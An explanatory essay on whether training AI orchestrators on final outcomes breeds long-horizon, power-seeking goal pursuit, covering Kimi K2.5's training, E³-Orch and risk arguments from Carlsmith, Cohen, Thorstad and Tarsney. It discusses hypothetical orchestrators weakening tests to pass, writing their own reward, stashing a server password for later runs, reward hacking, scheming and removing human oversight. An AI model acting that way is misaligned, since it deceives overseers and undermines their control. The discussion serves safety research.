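# Whether training AI orchestrators on final outcomes creates long-horizon goal pursuit

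## Orchestrators, subagents and the training signals they receive

An orchestrator is a language model that plans a task, hands parts of it to other model instances, called subagents, and combines their results. Delegating work this way suits tasks that are too long or too broad for one instance, but it is expensive. A language model is called an agent when it can use tools, such as a web search or a command line, and read each result before taking the next step. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a Claude orchestrator with Claude subagents beat a single Claude agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test of research tasks, and that such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary chat.

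Developers can train an orchestrator to copy recorded examples of good delegation, or they can let it attempt whole tasks and reward it when the final result is right. The second method interests AI safety researchers because, according to several arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, it produces systems that pursue goals over long periods.

### One run, from plan to answer

In a single run of Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator, called the lead agent, reads the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at once, which each carry out their own search task, evaluate the results and report back. If the lead agent needs more information after reading the reports, it starts more subagents or changes its strategy. Otherwise it stops, and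 another agent adds citations before the user gets the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts the choices in such a run into five types: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop.

A delegation call is a single decision by the orchestrator to hand a described task to a subagent. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system for creating subagents on demand, splits the call into an instruction, the relevant context, the tools the subagent may use and the model that will run it. In Anthropic's current software for building agents, a subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation history, so the prompt in the call has to contain every file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final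 message, which may be one paragraph about dozens of files the subagent read.

The wording of a call therefore matters a great deal. In an early version of the 2025 research system, the lead agent could issue an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. The company made most such corrections by rewriting prompts, which, unlike training, does not change the model.

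### A repair job with one score at the end

Suppose a billing program puts the wrong due dates on invoices and fails several of its tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. An orchestrator has to repair the program by delegating the searching, editing and testing.

The orchestrator writes a plan and asks a search subagent to find every place in the code that calculates a due date. Anthropic's coding tool includes a subagent of this kind, which can read files but not change them, and the caller sets how thorough the search should be. The subagent finds two files. The orchestrator then calls an editing subagent to correct the calculation in the first file and a testing subagent to run the tests. Two tests of reminder emails, which rely on the second file, still fail. The orchestrator requests another edit and another test run, receives a report that all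 the tests pass, and stops after five delegation calls in total.

The training program then runs the final tests and gives the orchestrator a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. It does not grade the plan, the search report or the number of calls.

The whole attempt, from the first line of the plan to the reward, is one episode. The 1 or 0 is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final state of the project. It is also a sparse reward, one that arrives rarely, in this case once. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) formalizes this for a model's answer to a prompt. In its formulation, every token earns a reward of zero except the last, the marker that ends the answer, which earns the score for the whole answer.

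The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in real orchestrators. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 tool calls. Its developers describe the feedback its orchestrator learns from as "delayed, sparse, and non-stationary". Non-stationary means that the response to the same action changes over time. The developers added temporary extra rewards early in training to help the model learn.

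### How the score changes the model

Reinforcement learning, in its simplest form, has the model try the same task several times, scores each attempt, and makes the actions from above-average attempts more likely and those from below-average attempts less likely. Then it repeats this with other tasks. The basic rule, which researchers call a policy-gradient update, looks like this:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(R_i - \bar{R}\right) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

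- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. The arrow means "replace the old value with the new one".
- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
- $N$ is the number of attempts at the task, and $i$ numbers them.
- $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of all $N$ attempts.
- $t$ counts the actions within an attempt. $a_{i,t}$ is the action the model took at that point, and $s_{i,t}$ is everything it had in front of it: the task, its plan and the reports so far.
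- $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model, with its present weights, takes that action in that situation.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\ldots)$ is the direction in which to move the weights so that the action becomes more likely.

Han and Hu give the rule in this form, with an extra ratio that corrects for small differences between the model that generated the attempts and the model being trained. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces it to a direction that makes an action more likely and a number for how good the action was. Subtracting the average makes single updates less noisy without changing the expected direction of the update. Strictly speaking, each action is one token and a delegation call contains many, but the same logic applies if the whole call is treated as a single action.

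Say the orchestrator tries the billing repair eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25. Every action in the two successful attempts gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and every action in the six failures gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

The subagents' own actions do not appear in the formula. *E³-Orch* (2026), a method for training orchestrators, changes only the orchestrator's weights, $\theta$, and treats the subagents as part of the environment. Kimi's subagents also stay frozen while the orchestrator learns. The probability of a whole run is a product of the orchestrator's choices and the environment's responses, and since the responses do not depend on $\theta$, they drop out when one takes the gradient. The trainer can therefore run the job and use the score without modeling how the editing subagent works.

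### How far ahead the score reaches

The horizon of a training method is how far ahead the consequences lie that the method counts when it adjusts an action. Textbooks express it through the return, the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. If $\gamma$ were 0, the search call in the repair job would earn nothing, because its only reward comes four delegations later. Lambert notes that practitioners who train language models on human feedback set $\gamma$ to 1 because they treat the whole output as the thing to improve, and Han and Hu's model of the process has no discounting either. Without discounting, every action in the repair job has the same return, the final 1 or 0, and the horizon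 of the first search call extends to the end of the episode.

It reaches no further. If the repaired program breaks a month later and a customer complains, nothing in this update changes.

A long task can also have a short horizon. Suppose a person graded the search report as soon as it arrived, and the trainer adjusted the search call using only that grade. The job would still take five delegations, but the horizon for the search call would be one step.

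A long horizon raises the problem of credit assignment, or working out which of many actions deserve credit for a result. The formula does not do this within a single attempt. Lambert points out that methods without a separate model to predict the value of each step give every token in the sequence the same weight. If the orchestrator ordered the same search twice and the tests passed anyway, the redundant second search gets the same +0.75 as every other action.

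What sorts useful actions from useless ones is the comparison across attempts. Suppose the eight attempts divided as follows.

| What the orchestrator did | Successful attempts (+0.75 each) | Failed attempts (−0.25 each) | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests before stopping | 2 | 2 | +1.0 |
| Stopped without running the tests | 0 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Ordered the same search twice | 1 | 3 | 0 |
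| Ordered the search once | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Testing before stopping becomes more likely, stopping without testing becomes less likely, and the duplicate search stays about as likely as before. The information that testing helps came only from the final scores of several attempts.

How well this sorting works depends on which attempts were sampled. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the update as raising the probability of actions correlated with high return, but those actions may not have caused it. If the duplicate search had happened to appear in both successful attempts and only two of the failures, it would have received the same +1.0 as running the tests. More attempts make such accidents rarer. However, Lambert observes that rewards of 0 or 1 are noisier than scores that cluster together, and Zhang argues, without a formal proof, that the contribution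 of any one decision gets harder to detect as runs grow longer.

### Learning from recordings, and the question

Imitation training adjusts a model to make each action in a recorded run more likely, given everything that came before it. Each recorded delegation call is a separate training target. The adjustment doesn't use a score for the final tests, though someone may have used one to choose the recordings.

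Imitation and reinforcement learning use similar updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the policy-gradient update as learning from labelled examples, except that the labels are the model's own actions, each weighted by how well things turned out. In both methods, the same term in the formula makes an action more likely. The methods differ in whose actions the model learns from and in what determines the weight. In the repair job, reinforcement learning on the outcome adjusts the first search call according to test results four delegations later, while imitation adjusts it according to what a recording contains at that point.

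Over many delegations and episodes, reward for final outcomes might push a model towards long-horizon goal pursuit, meaning that it chooses actions for the distant results it expects from them and changes course when those actions stop serving those results. The question is whether this happens, and whether training a model to imitate single delegation calls has the same effect.

An answer has to distinguish between what training rewards, what the orchestrator learns to do, and what it aims at. In the repair job, training rewards passing the final tests. The orchestrator might learn to run the tests before it stops or, if the editing subagent can change the final tests, to have that subagent weaken them. An orchestrator that passes nearly every time could be aiming to pass, aiming at something else that passing helps it achieve, or following habits that happened to score well on the training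 projects.

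## What consequentialist goal pursuit means and why outcome training is expected to cause it

To tell whether an orchestrator is aiming at a result or following habits, evaluators have to watch what it does when the usual route to the result is blocked or the result is already there, because the final score does not distinguish the two.

Consequentialist goal pursuit means choosing actions for their expected results. An agent that does this changes its methods when circumstances change but keeps aiming for the same result. It also takes instrumental steps, which are actions that have no value of their own but make a later result more likely. In the billing repair, searching for files is an instrumental step, since nobody wants a list of files for its own sake.

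Other definitions refer to what goes on inside the system. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls an AI goal-directed if it is best understood as making and carrying out plans for some objective, using a model of the world. A definition based on behavior is easier to test because it does not require reading the model's internals, but testing a finite number of situations never quite settles whether a system meets it. Goal pursuit also comes in degrees. For example, an orchestrator may adapt well to a missing file but badly to a job whose purpose has changed.

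### Habits, plans in the prompt and reward

An orchestrator can respond flexibly out of habit. After thousands of failed test runs in training, it may have learned to answer a failure report with a new edit and a missing file with a new search, without any idea of what the edits are for. A dozen such rules look a lot like judgment as long as every situation resembles one from training. But suppose the billing program is correct and the final tests contain the wrong dates, so that no rule about failure reports helps. The orchestrator's response would then depend on its goal. It would report the fault in the tests if it were pursuing correct invoices, but might look for a way around them if it were only trying to pass.

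The flexibility can also come from whoever wrote the prompt. If the instructions tell the orchestrator to hand an edit to a stronger model after two failures, it is following a plan when it does so, and deleting that instruction would test this. A prompt that states only the goal is a harder case, because the orchestrator has to find the means itself. It then pursues a result, but only because someone told it to. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, compares this to a person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. Such an AI pursues distant results only in response to certain instructions, and different copies of it may have different instructions. If the goal came from the prompt, the orchestrator should stop pursuing it when the prompt is removed.

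Nor is pursuing a result the same as pursuing reward. The reward is a number that the training program computes, and a model could learn to steer towards passing tests without any notion of that number. Carlsmith sorts models that perform well in training by what they are after:

- "Reward-on-the-episode seekers" value some part of the reward process for its own sake.
- "Training saints" pursue the goal that the reward process specifies.
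- Misgeneralized models pursue some other goal and do not set out to get reward.
- Schemers seek reward now as a way to gain power later.

A model of any of these types could plan carefully and score 1 on the billing job. The types differ when the orchestrator can get that score without passing the tests, for instance by writing the 1 into the record directly. A reward seeker, unlike a training saint, has a reason to do this.

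### Three test cases

Suppose the editing subagent crashes halfway through and the orchestrator gives the edit to another one. This could be goal pursuit, since the orchestrator changed the means and kept the intended result, but it could also be a habit of trying another subagent after a failure, which is easy to learn. Varying the reason for the failure gives better evidence. If the subagent lacked a file path, an orchestrator pursuing the result should send the path. If another subagent has already fixed the bug, it should drop the subtask. An orchestrator that reassigns the work in both cases is reacting to the failure report.

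An orchestrator that always searches, edits, runs the tests and stops does not meet the definition, even if it does well and its checklist is full of instrumental steps, because its next action never depends on what the last one achieved. It would search and edit even if all the tests passed at the outset. Its steps were fixed in advance, either by a person or by training. The same would be true of a checklist with two hundred steps, so the length of a job is a poor guide to whether the system doing it pursues goals.

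Another orchestrator finishes the repair and then, before it stops, has a subagent copy a server password into a folder that later runs can read. The password doesn't help with the final tests. If the orchestrator saved it for later use, it has a beyond-episode goal, an aim concerning what happens after the period over which training gives reward. But it may have no such aim. Saving things can be useful during a long run, as when Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to memory, and a model that learned to do this might do it at the wrong moment. A user might also have asked for the copy. The behavior counts as goal pursuit only if it depends on whether later runs can use the password, so that the orchestrator finds another place when someone deletes the folder and doesn't save the password when no later run could read it.

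### Bounded and ambitious pursuit

An orchestrator may try very hard to get the tests to pass, then stop pursuing that goal once the job ends. This differs from what Carlsmith calls ambition in his later essay, which is how much an AI wants the power it could gain by going rogue, for example by resisting shutdown. Ambition typically requires a long horizon, because power takes time to acquire and use. It also requires a concern with consequences, because power is a means of bringing them about. Arguments that AI could disempower humanity depend on this kind of ambition, and an orchestrator's determination to finish a repair does not amount to it.

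Carlsmith notes that a model that wants only the reward on its current episode could still deceive its overseers, or even try to escape, to get that reward, especially if the episode is long.

How well an episode boundary limits an agent's goals depends partly on the agent's environment. On the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a design called "Boxed Myopic AI." The agent talks with a person inside a sealed room, and the episode ends when the person presses the button that opens the door. The agent may understand how its words would affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen conceded that the design would be inconvenient for uses that need frequent contact with the economy. An orchestrator that searches the web and edits live software is not isolated in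 this way, so its effects on the outside world could change its reward before the episode ends.

### The argument in five premises

The expectation that outcome training leads to ambitious pursuit rests on five premises, and each could be false even if the others were true.

| Premise | How it could fail | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome reward credits each delegation through its consequences. | Developers grade single steps, or add so many other rewards that the final result counts for little. | How orchestrators are trained on outcomes in practice; What imitating single delegation calls selects for |
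| 2. Episodes are long enough for instrumental steps to pay. | Attempts end before any groundwork brings a return. | Experiments that shorten the optimisation horizon; How episode length limits what the training rewards |
| 3. The signal is strong enough to teach those steps. | One score for hundreds of actions is too noisy to learn from. | What a single reward at the end can teach |
| 4. The model learns a general disposition to steer towards results, not a set of habits. | It learns narrow rules, such as repeating whatever failed. | Why outcome reward favours trying again; Whether the training pressure becomes a goal in the model |
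| 5. That disposition reaches aims for which power is useful. | Its aims end with the task, or other motives outweigh the attraction of power. | How episode length limits what the training rewards; Whether the training pressure becomes a goal in the model |

When the trainer scores only the end result, the update on average strengthens a search call to the extent that searching made success more likely, given how the subagents and the program actually behave. Training therefore tends to reward any ability to foresee an action's consequences. Imitation learning does not create this pressure because it is consequence-blind, meaning that its update for an action does not depend on what that action caused.

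Longer episodes and more varied tasks strengthen the effect. In a one-step episode an action has to be good in itself, but in a longer one, more of its value can come from what it makes possible later. A few habits may get as much reward as planning ahead on a narrow set of tasks, but across thousands of different projects, with subagents failing in different ways, a general ability to work out what would help should do better than a separate rule for every case. The early signs of goal pursuit would be modest, such as ignoring distractions in the middle of a task or getting access to a server before starting work.

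However, orchestrators begin as imitators of human text, and a helpful character rarely interferes with tasks like fixing a billing program, so outcome training may leave much of that character in place. The argument does not include an estimate of how much outcome training would wear that character down.

### The strongest versions of the case

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that if developers give an advanced system the objective of maximizing its reward and at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop when it can. They extend the claim to all "long-term planning agents." Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Cohen for the Center for AI Policy's podcast, gave the article's definition of these agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a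 given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen named long-horizon reinforcement learning agents as the central example in current research.

Cohen argues that advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximizing reward, and that maximizing expected reward requires eliminating potential threats to it. Since the chance of an interruption never falls to zero, the agent can always gain something by reducing it further. Cohen also doubts that testing would help, because an agent that recognizes a test has an incentive to behave well until the test is over. He and his co-authors therefore propose a ban on building sufficiently capable agents of this type.

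This is a strong argument about an agent that chooses its actions by expected reward. Whether outcome training turns a language model into such an agent is a separate question. Cohen said that harm doesn't follow from the definition alone, since some long-term planners would be benign. He also called chatbots trained on human feedback "not very strong" reinforcement learners, which owe their abilities to imitating human text. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* makes a related argument, but only about "brain-like" systems that learn by reinforcement with a model of their surroundings, and it describes language models as profoundly different. Neither argument gives much direct support to the fourth premise for an orchestrator.

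Carlsmith's 2023 report comes closer to describing orchestrators. It covers models trained first on large amounts of data and then on feedback from diverse, long, real-world tasks. A footnote extends the discussion to agents built around language models, to the extent that developers train them end to end rather than just assembling them from separately trained parts. Kimi's orchestrator falls somewhere between these two cases, because it learns from final results while its subagents stay frozen.

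Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model of this kind that is somewhat better than human level, understands its own situation and is coherently goal-directed. By scheming, he means performing well in training in substantial part to gain power later. His main reason is that good performance may be a useful way to gain power, in which case a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to perform well. The goals that lead to good performance without power-seeking are much more specific. However, a schemer has to reason back from its distant goal and watch for opportunities, which may reduce its performance. He also thinks developers could lower the risk by training on shorter tasks.

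Carlsmith calls the 25% a gut estimate. It also presupposes goal-directedness, an assumption he does not consider innocuous. It is therefore evidence about the fifth premise only if the fourth is true.

In the later essay, Carlsmith considers two ways ambition might arise. Training could produce it by accident, as one of many odd drives, or developers could create it on purpose because customers want AIs that tenaciously pursue results over long periods. He takes the deliberate route more seriously, but sees clear commercial demand only for horizons of, say, several years, not for products that try to shape the whole future.

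### From goal pursuit to power

Even if outcome training makes an orchestrator steer towards results in general, the orchestrator still needs a reason to seek power. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. For example, a destroyed robot can't fetch coffee, and resources and information help with most goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this answer treats several different claims as one. Power could raise the chance of achieving most goals even if most agents don't pursue it, and agents could pursue some power without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. The risk argument requires them to go that far. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values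 fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

Thorstad grants that AI systems learn wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he argues that catastrophe would take a much larger error. The system would have to count human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the harm. He points out that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal of morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about orchestrators,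 because it shows how a chat model answers a direct moral question, and nobody asks an orchestrator such a question partway through a long task that will be scored on its outcome.

There is also a mathematical version of the argument, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. They define the power of a situation by how much an agent could get out of it, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

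- $s$ is the agent's present state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here strictly between 0 and 1.
- $R$ is a reward function, which gives each state a number. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the reward functions one considers possible.
- $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted total reward that an agent acting perfectly would collect from $s$ onwards.
- Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for where the agent already is. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

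Their theorems show, roughly, that states with more options have more power for most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of four places, with its reward depending only on where it ends up. Across all the ways to assign five different rewards to these five outcomes, shutting down is best in one-fifth of them.

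Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that the count depends on how one draws the map. If one adds a harmless region with twenty places to stay, where the agent only counts sheep, the same method puts the best end point there in twenty cases out of twenty-five. So either developers can keep agents harmless by offering them such a region, or counting states is a bad way to predict behavior. He also objects to shuffling values among outcomes, because training does not assign them at random. It is not just luck that a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, rather than the reverse.

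The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers an earlier version of the critique, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney considers the objections "primarily negative", meaning that they expose a lack of support for the power-seeking claim without showing that it is false. To provide more general support, he drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximizes the expected value of the final outcome alone. Since an observer doesn't know the agent's goals, Tarsney assigns values to outcomes at random, without favoring any outcome in advance or ruling out any assignment.

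Under these conditions, power is useful for most goals on several definitions of power. But we often can't tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. In the repair job, ten extra subagents and permission to edit the test files are both forms of power, and which is worth more depends on whether the orchestrator wants correct invoices or a passing score. Tarsney finds that predictions improve for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is plausible because, in the limiting case, an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favorite, so no other position would suit it better, whatever it wanted.

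Tarsney's result supplies much of the missing general proof. It does not answer the bank example, because its random values represent an observer's ignorance, not what training has instilled. Tarsney claims only to have partly vindicated one premise of the risk argument, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and he doubts that optimization must produce such agents. Carlsmith shares that doubt, and thinks that how much an inconsistent agent would lose matters more than the fact that it could lose something.

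The fifth premise therefore depends on what training does to restraint. Carlsmith agrees with Thorstad that other motives can outweigh ambition, particularly where few routes to power are open. But he notes that, other things equal, having to obey the law makes it harder for an AI to make money wherever it could break the law unnoticed. Restraint can make success harder in the repair job too. Suppose the two successful attempts out of eight had passed because the orchestrator had the final tests weakened. The update would then push the orchestrator towards what it did in those two attempts and away from what it did in the six honest failures. Thorstad presumably learned not to rob banks among people who cared how he got his money. If the trainer checks only the final tests, an orchestrator's restraint has to come from its earlier training or from additional checks, and it has to survive updates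 like these.

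## How orchestrators are trained on outcomes in practice

The trainer in the repair job checks only the final tests. Moonshot used a more complicated score to train Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026 that Zhang calls the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot rewarded the final result throughout training, but for part of that time it also rewarded the orchestrator simply for using subagents.

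### One learner among frozen subagents

Moonshot calls its method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. The model did not start from nothing. Kimi's developers had already fine-tuned it on example responses, which they generated with earlier Kimi models and in-house expert models and then checked in several stages. PARL then worked as follows:

1. The orchestrator gets a task. At each stage it either uses a tool itself or creates a group of subagents that work at the same time.
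2. The subagents run on a saved earlier version of the model, whose weights no longer change. They do their work and report back.
3. The orchestrator reads the reports and either acts again or gives its answer.
4. The training program gives the whole run one reward and updates only the orchestrator.

The update is the same as in the repair job, but with some safeguards. For example, it skips any token whose probability has moved too far since the model generated the attempt. The developers found this essential for keeping training stable on long tasks with many tool calls.

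The subagents again count as part of the environment, and the developers had two reasons for this design. Whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents worked well, so a shared score would teach them many wrong lessons. Training would also become unstable if the subagents kept changing while the orchestrator was learning to use them. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the arrangement to a football team in which only the coach learns.

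Even with frozen subagents, the score depends partly on luck. If the orchestrator writes a good instruction and the subagent carries it out badly, the instruction still gets a low score. The developers also changed the subagents during training, starting with small models to save computing time and switching to larger ones later.

### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

The reward for a run $y$ on a task $x$ has three parts:

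$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

- $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the success and quality of the final solution.
- $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents.
- $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it when subagents complete the subtasks they received.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights, which the developers gradually lower to zero during training.

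Reward shaping adds reward terms for intermediate behavior to make learning easier. Here it addresses two failures. In serial collapse, the orchestrator stops delegating and lets a single agent do everything. In spurious parallelism, it creates many subagents without dividing the task usefully, just to collect the extra reward. The developers call this reward hacking, meaning getting a high score in a way the designers did not want.

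A made-up example shows how each term changes the best strategy. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator succeeds in 30% of runs when it works alone, but in only 20% when it properly divides the task, because it is still bad at delegating. It could also do the work alone while creating many pointless subagents, few of which finish anything. Let $r_{\text{parallel}}$ have a weight of 0.3 and equal 1 whenever the orchestrator creates subagents. Let $r_{\text{finish}}$ have a weight of 0.2 and equal 0.8 when it properly divides the task and 0.1 when it creates the pointless subagents.

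| Strategy | Early, success only | With the parallel bonus | With both bonuses | Late, success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Divide the task properly | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Work alone and create pointless subagents | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

If success were the only reward early on, the orchestrator would learn to avoid delegation before it could get good at it. The parallel bonus by itself makes the pointless crowd the best strategy. With both bonuses, proper division is the best strategy. In the last column, the assumed success rate of proper division has risen to 60% with practice, so the bonuses are no longer needed.

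Even with the finishing bonus, an orchestrator can earn both bonuses without doing useful work by giving subagents trivial subtasks that they finish easily. Lowering the bonus weights to zero removes this incentive, but the orchestrator may keep assigning trivial subtasks if they don't harm the final result.

### Critical steps

The developers also limit how long a run may take, and they measure its length in a way that favors parallel work:

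$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

- $T$ is the number of stages in the run, and $t$ numbers them.
- $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one.
- $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number of steps subagent $i$ takes in that stage. Only the slowest subagent counts.

Suppose an orchestrator needs three contracts read, which takes 12, 8 and 10 steps. If it sends out one subagent at a time, the run has (1 + 12) + (1 + 8) + (1 + 10) = 33 critical steps. If it sends out all three at once, the run has 1 + 12 = 13, although the total amount of work hardly changes. Adding ten subagents that each do two steps of busywork leaves the count at 13. Splitting the longest contract between two subagents, with six steps each, lowers it to 1 + 10 = 11. If the limit is 20 critical steps,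 the orchestrator can finish only by running subagents in parallel.

The training tasks also encourage delegation. The developers wrote synthetic tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its step and tool-call limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel, so it has to discover that this helps, even after the bonuses end. At that point delegation is purely instrumental, because it is rewarded only through its effect on the final result.

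But if nearly every training task favors splitting, an orchestrator that splits by habit will score about as well as one that judges each task on its merits. A task in which each part depends on the one before would test judgment better, because a good orchestrator should not split it.

### What counts as a good result

$r_{\text{perf}}$ is more complex than a 1 or 0 for passing tests. K2.5's broader reinforcement learning uses fixed rules to score tasks with checkable solutions, including agentic tasks. It also uses generative reward models, which are language models that grade an output against written criteria such as helpfulness, the right amount of detail and strict instruction following. These grades supplement the rule-based score for search and coding agents, among others. PARL uses the same underlying algorithms, so some of this grading may have applied to orchestration too.

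The developers also train the model to use fewer tokens. Their method, Toggle, alternates between a phase that rewards correct answers as usual, whatever their length, and a phase that gives no reward to correct answers over a token budget, unless the model still fails too often on that problem. When they tried this on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, its answers became 25 to 30% shorter with almost no loss of quality, and it repeated its checks much less often. Rewards of this kind discourage effort that doesn't improve the result, so they mildly counteract relentless pursuit of a goal.

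### Speed and quality

Kimi's developers compared K2.5 working alone with K2.5 directing subagents on three tests. BrowseComp involves finding facts that are hard to locate on the web, WideSearch involves collecting large sets of facts, and an in-house test covers tasks such as mass downloads and working with very long documents.

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
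| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the version with subagents also reached a given quality 3 to 4.5 times faster, and the advantage grew as the target rose.

The quality gains from subagents look smaller on closer inspection. A single K2.5 agent that discards its old context when it runs out of room scores 74.9 on BrowseComp, only 3.5 points below the version with subagents. The developers designed the in-house tasks to reward parallel work. Elsewhere, Moonshot AI reports BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% with subagents, without explaining why these differ from the other figures.

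These results don't show what PARL contributed either, because they compare many agents with one agent, not a trained orchestrator with an untrained one. Anthropic's research system also beat a single agent, though the company corrected it mostly by rewriting prompts. The training curves are somewhat more informative. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together while the developers were lowering the bonus for parallel work. If the bonus had been the only reason to delegate, delegation would probably have leveled off or declined as the bonus shrank. This suggests the orchestrator was learning to delegate from the reward for the final result, though the step limit may account for much of the increase in delegation.

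### Puppeteer and E³-Orch

Puppeteer, a 2025 method for training a central controller, is the closest academic candidate for a method that rewards only the team's result. Zhang's survey classifies it as direct work on rewards and orchestration but only indirect evidence about credit assignment, which is consistent with scoring the team as a whole. However, *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites it in a group of three methods whose objectives collectively include execution cost, so Puppeteer may have rewarded more than success.

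The orchestrator in E³-Orch works through milestones. It sets an intermediate objective, plans the subtasks, assigns them to frozen subagents, reads the results and then sets the next objective or answers. Liu and colleagues score each milestone and each plan separately, by running several continuations from the same point in a run. Each decision gets three rewards:

- **Performance** depends on how many continuations end in a correct final answer. It is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one that never succeeded in the same number of tries.
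- **Cost** compares the expense of what follows with the expense after alternative decisions at the same point. Cheaper decisions get a positive reward.
- **Completeness** is 1 if the decision is well formed and the subagents can carry it out, and 0 otherwise.

With four continuations, the performance reward is 0.50 if none succeeds, 0.78 if one does, 0.92 if two do and almost 1 if all four do. The reward therefore differs much more between decisions that never work and decisions that sometimes work than between decent decisions and reliable ones. Liu and colleagues then rescale each reward and take a weighted sum.

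E³-Orch beat the strongest competing methods by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks. Its training objective includes low resource use, so the orchestrator always has an incentive not to use more than the task needs, whereas Kimi's two bonuses are only a temporary aid.

| Method | What it rewards | What it trains | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Success and quality of the result; at first also parallel work and finished subtasks | The orchestrator | In tests, up to 15 orchestrator steps on BrowseComp and 100 on WideSearch |
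| Puppeteer | The team's result, possibly also cost | The orchestrator | — |
| E³-Orch | Correct final answers, low cost and workable plans, for each milestone and plan | The orchestrator | As many milestones as the orchestrator sets before it answers |

Training of this kind is still rare in the published literature. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, eight attach a reward or credit signal to the orchestrator, while 23 attach one to individual agents. Zhang warns that these counts describe the collection, not the field. As of May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop. In Kimi's case, the final score still affects that decision because the reward covers the whole run, including its end.

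### Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3

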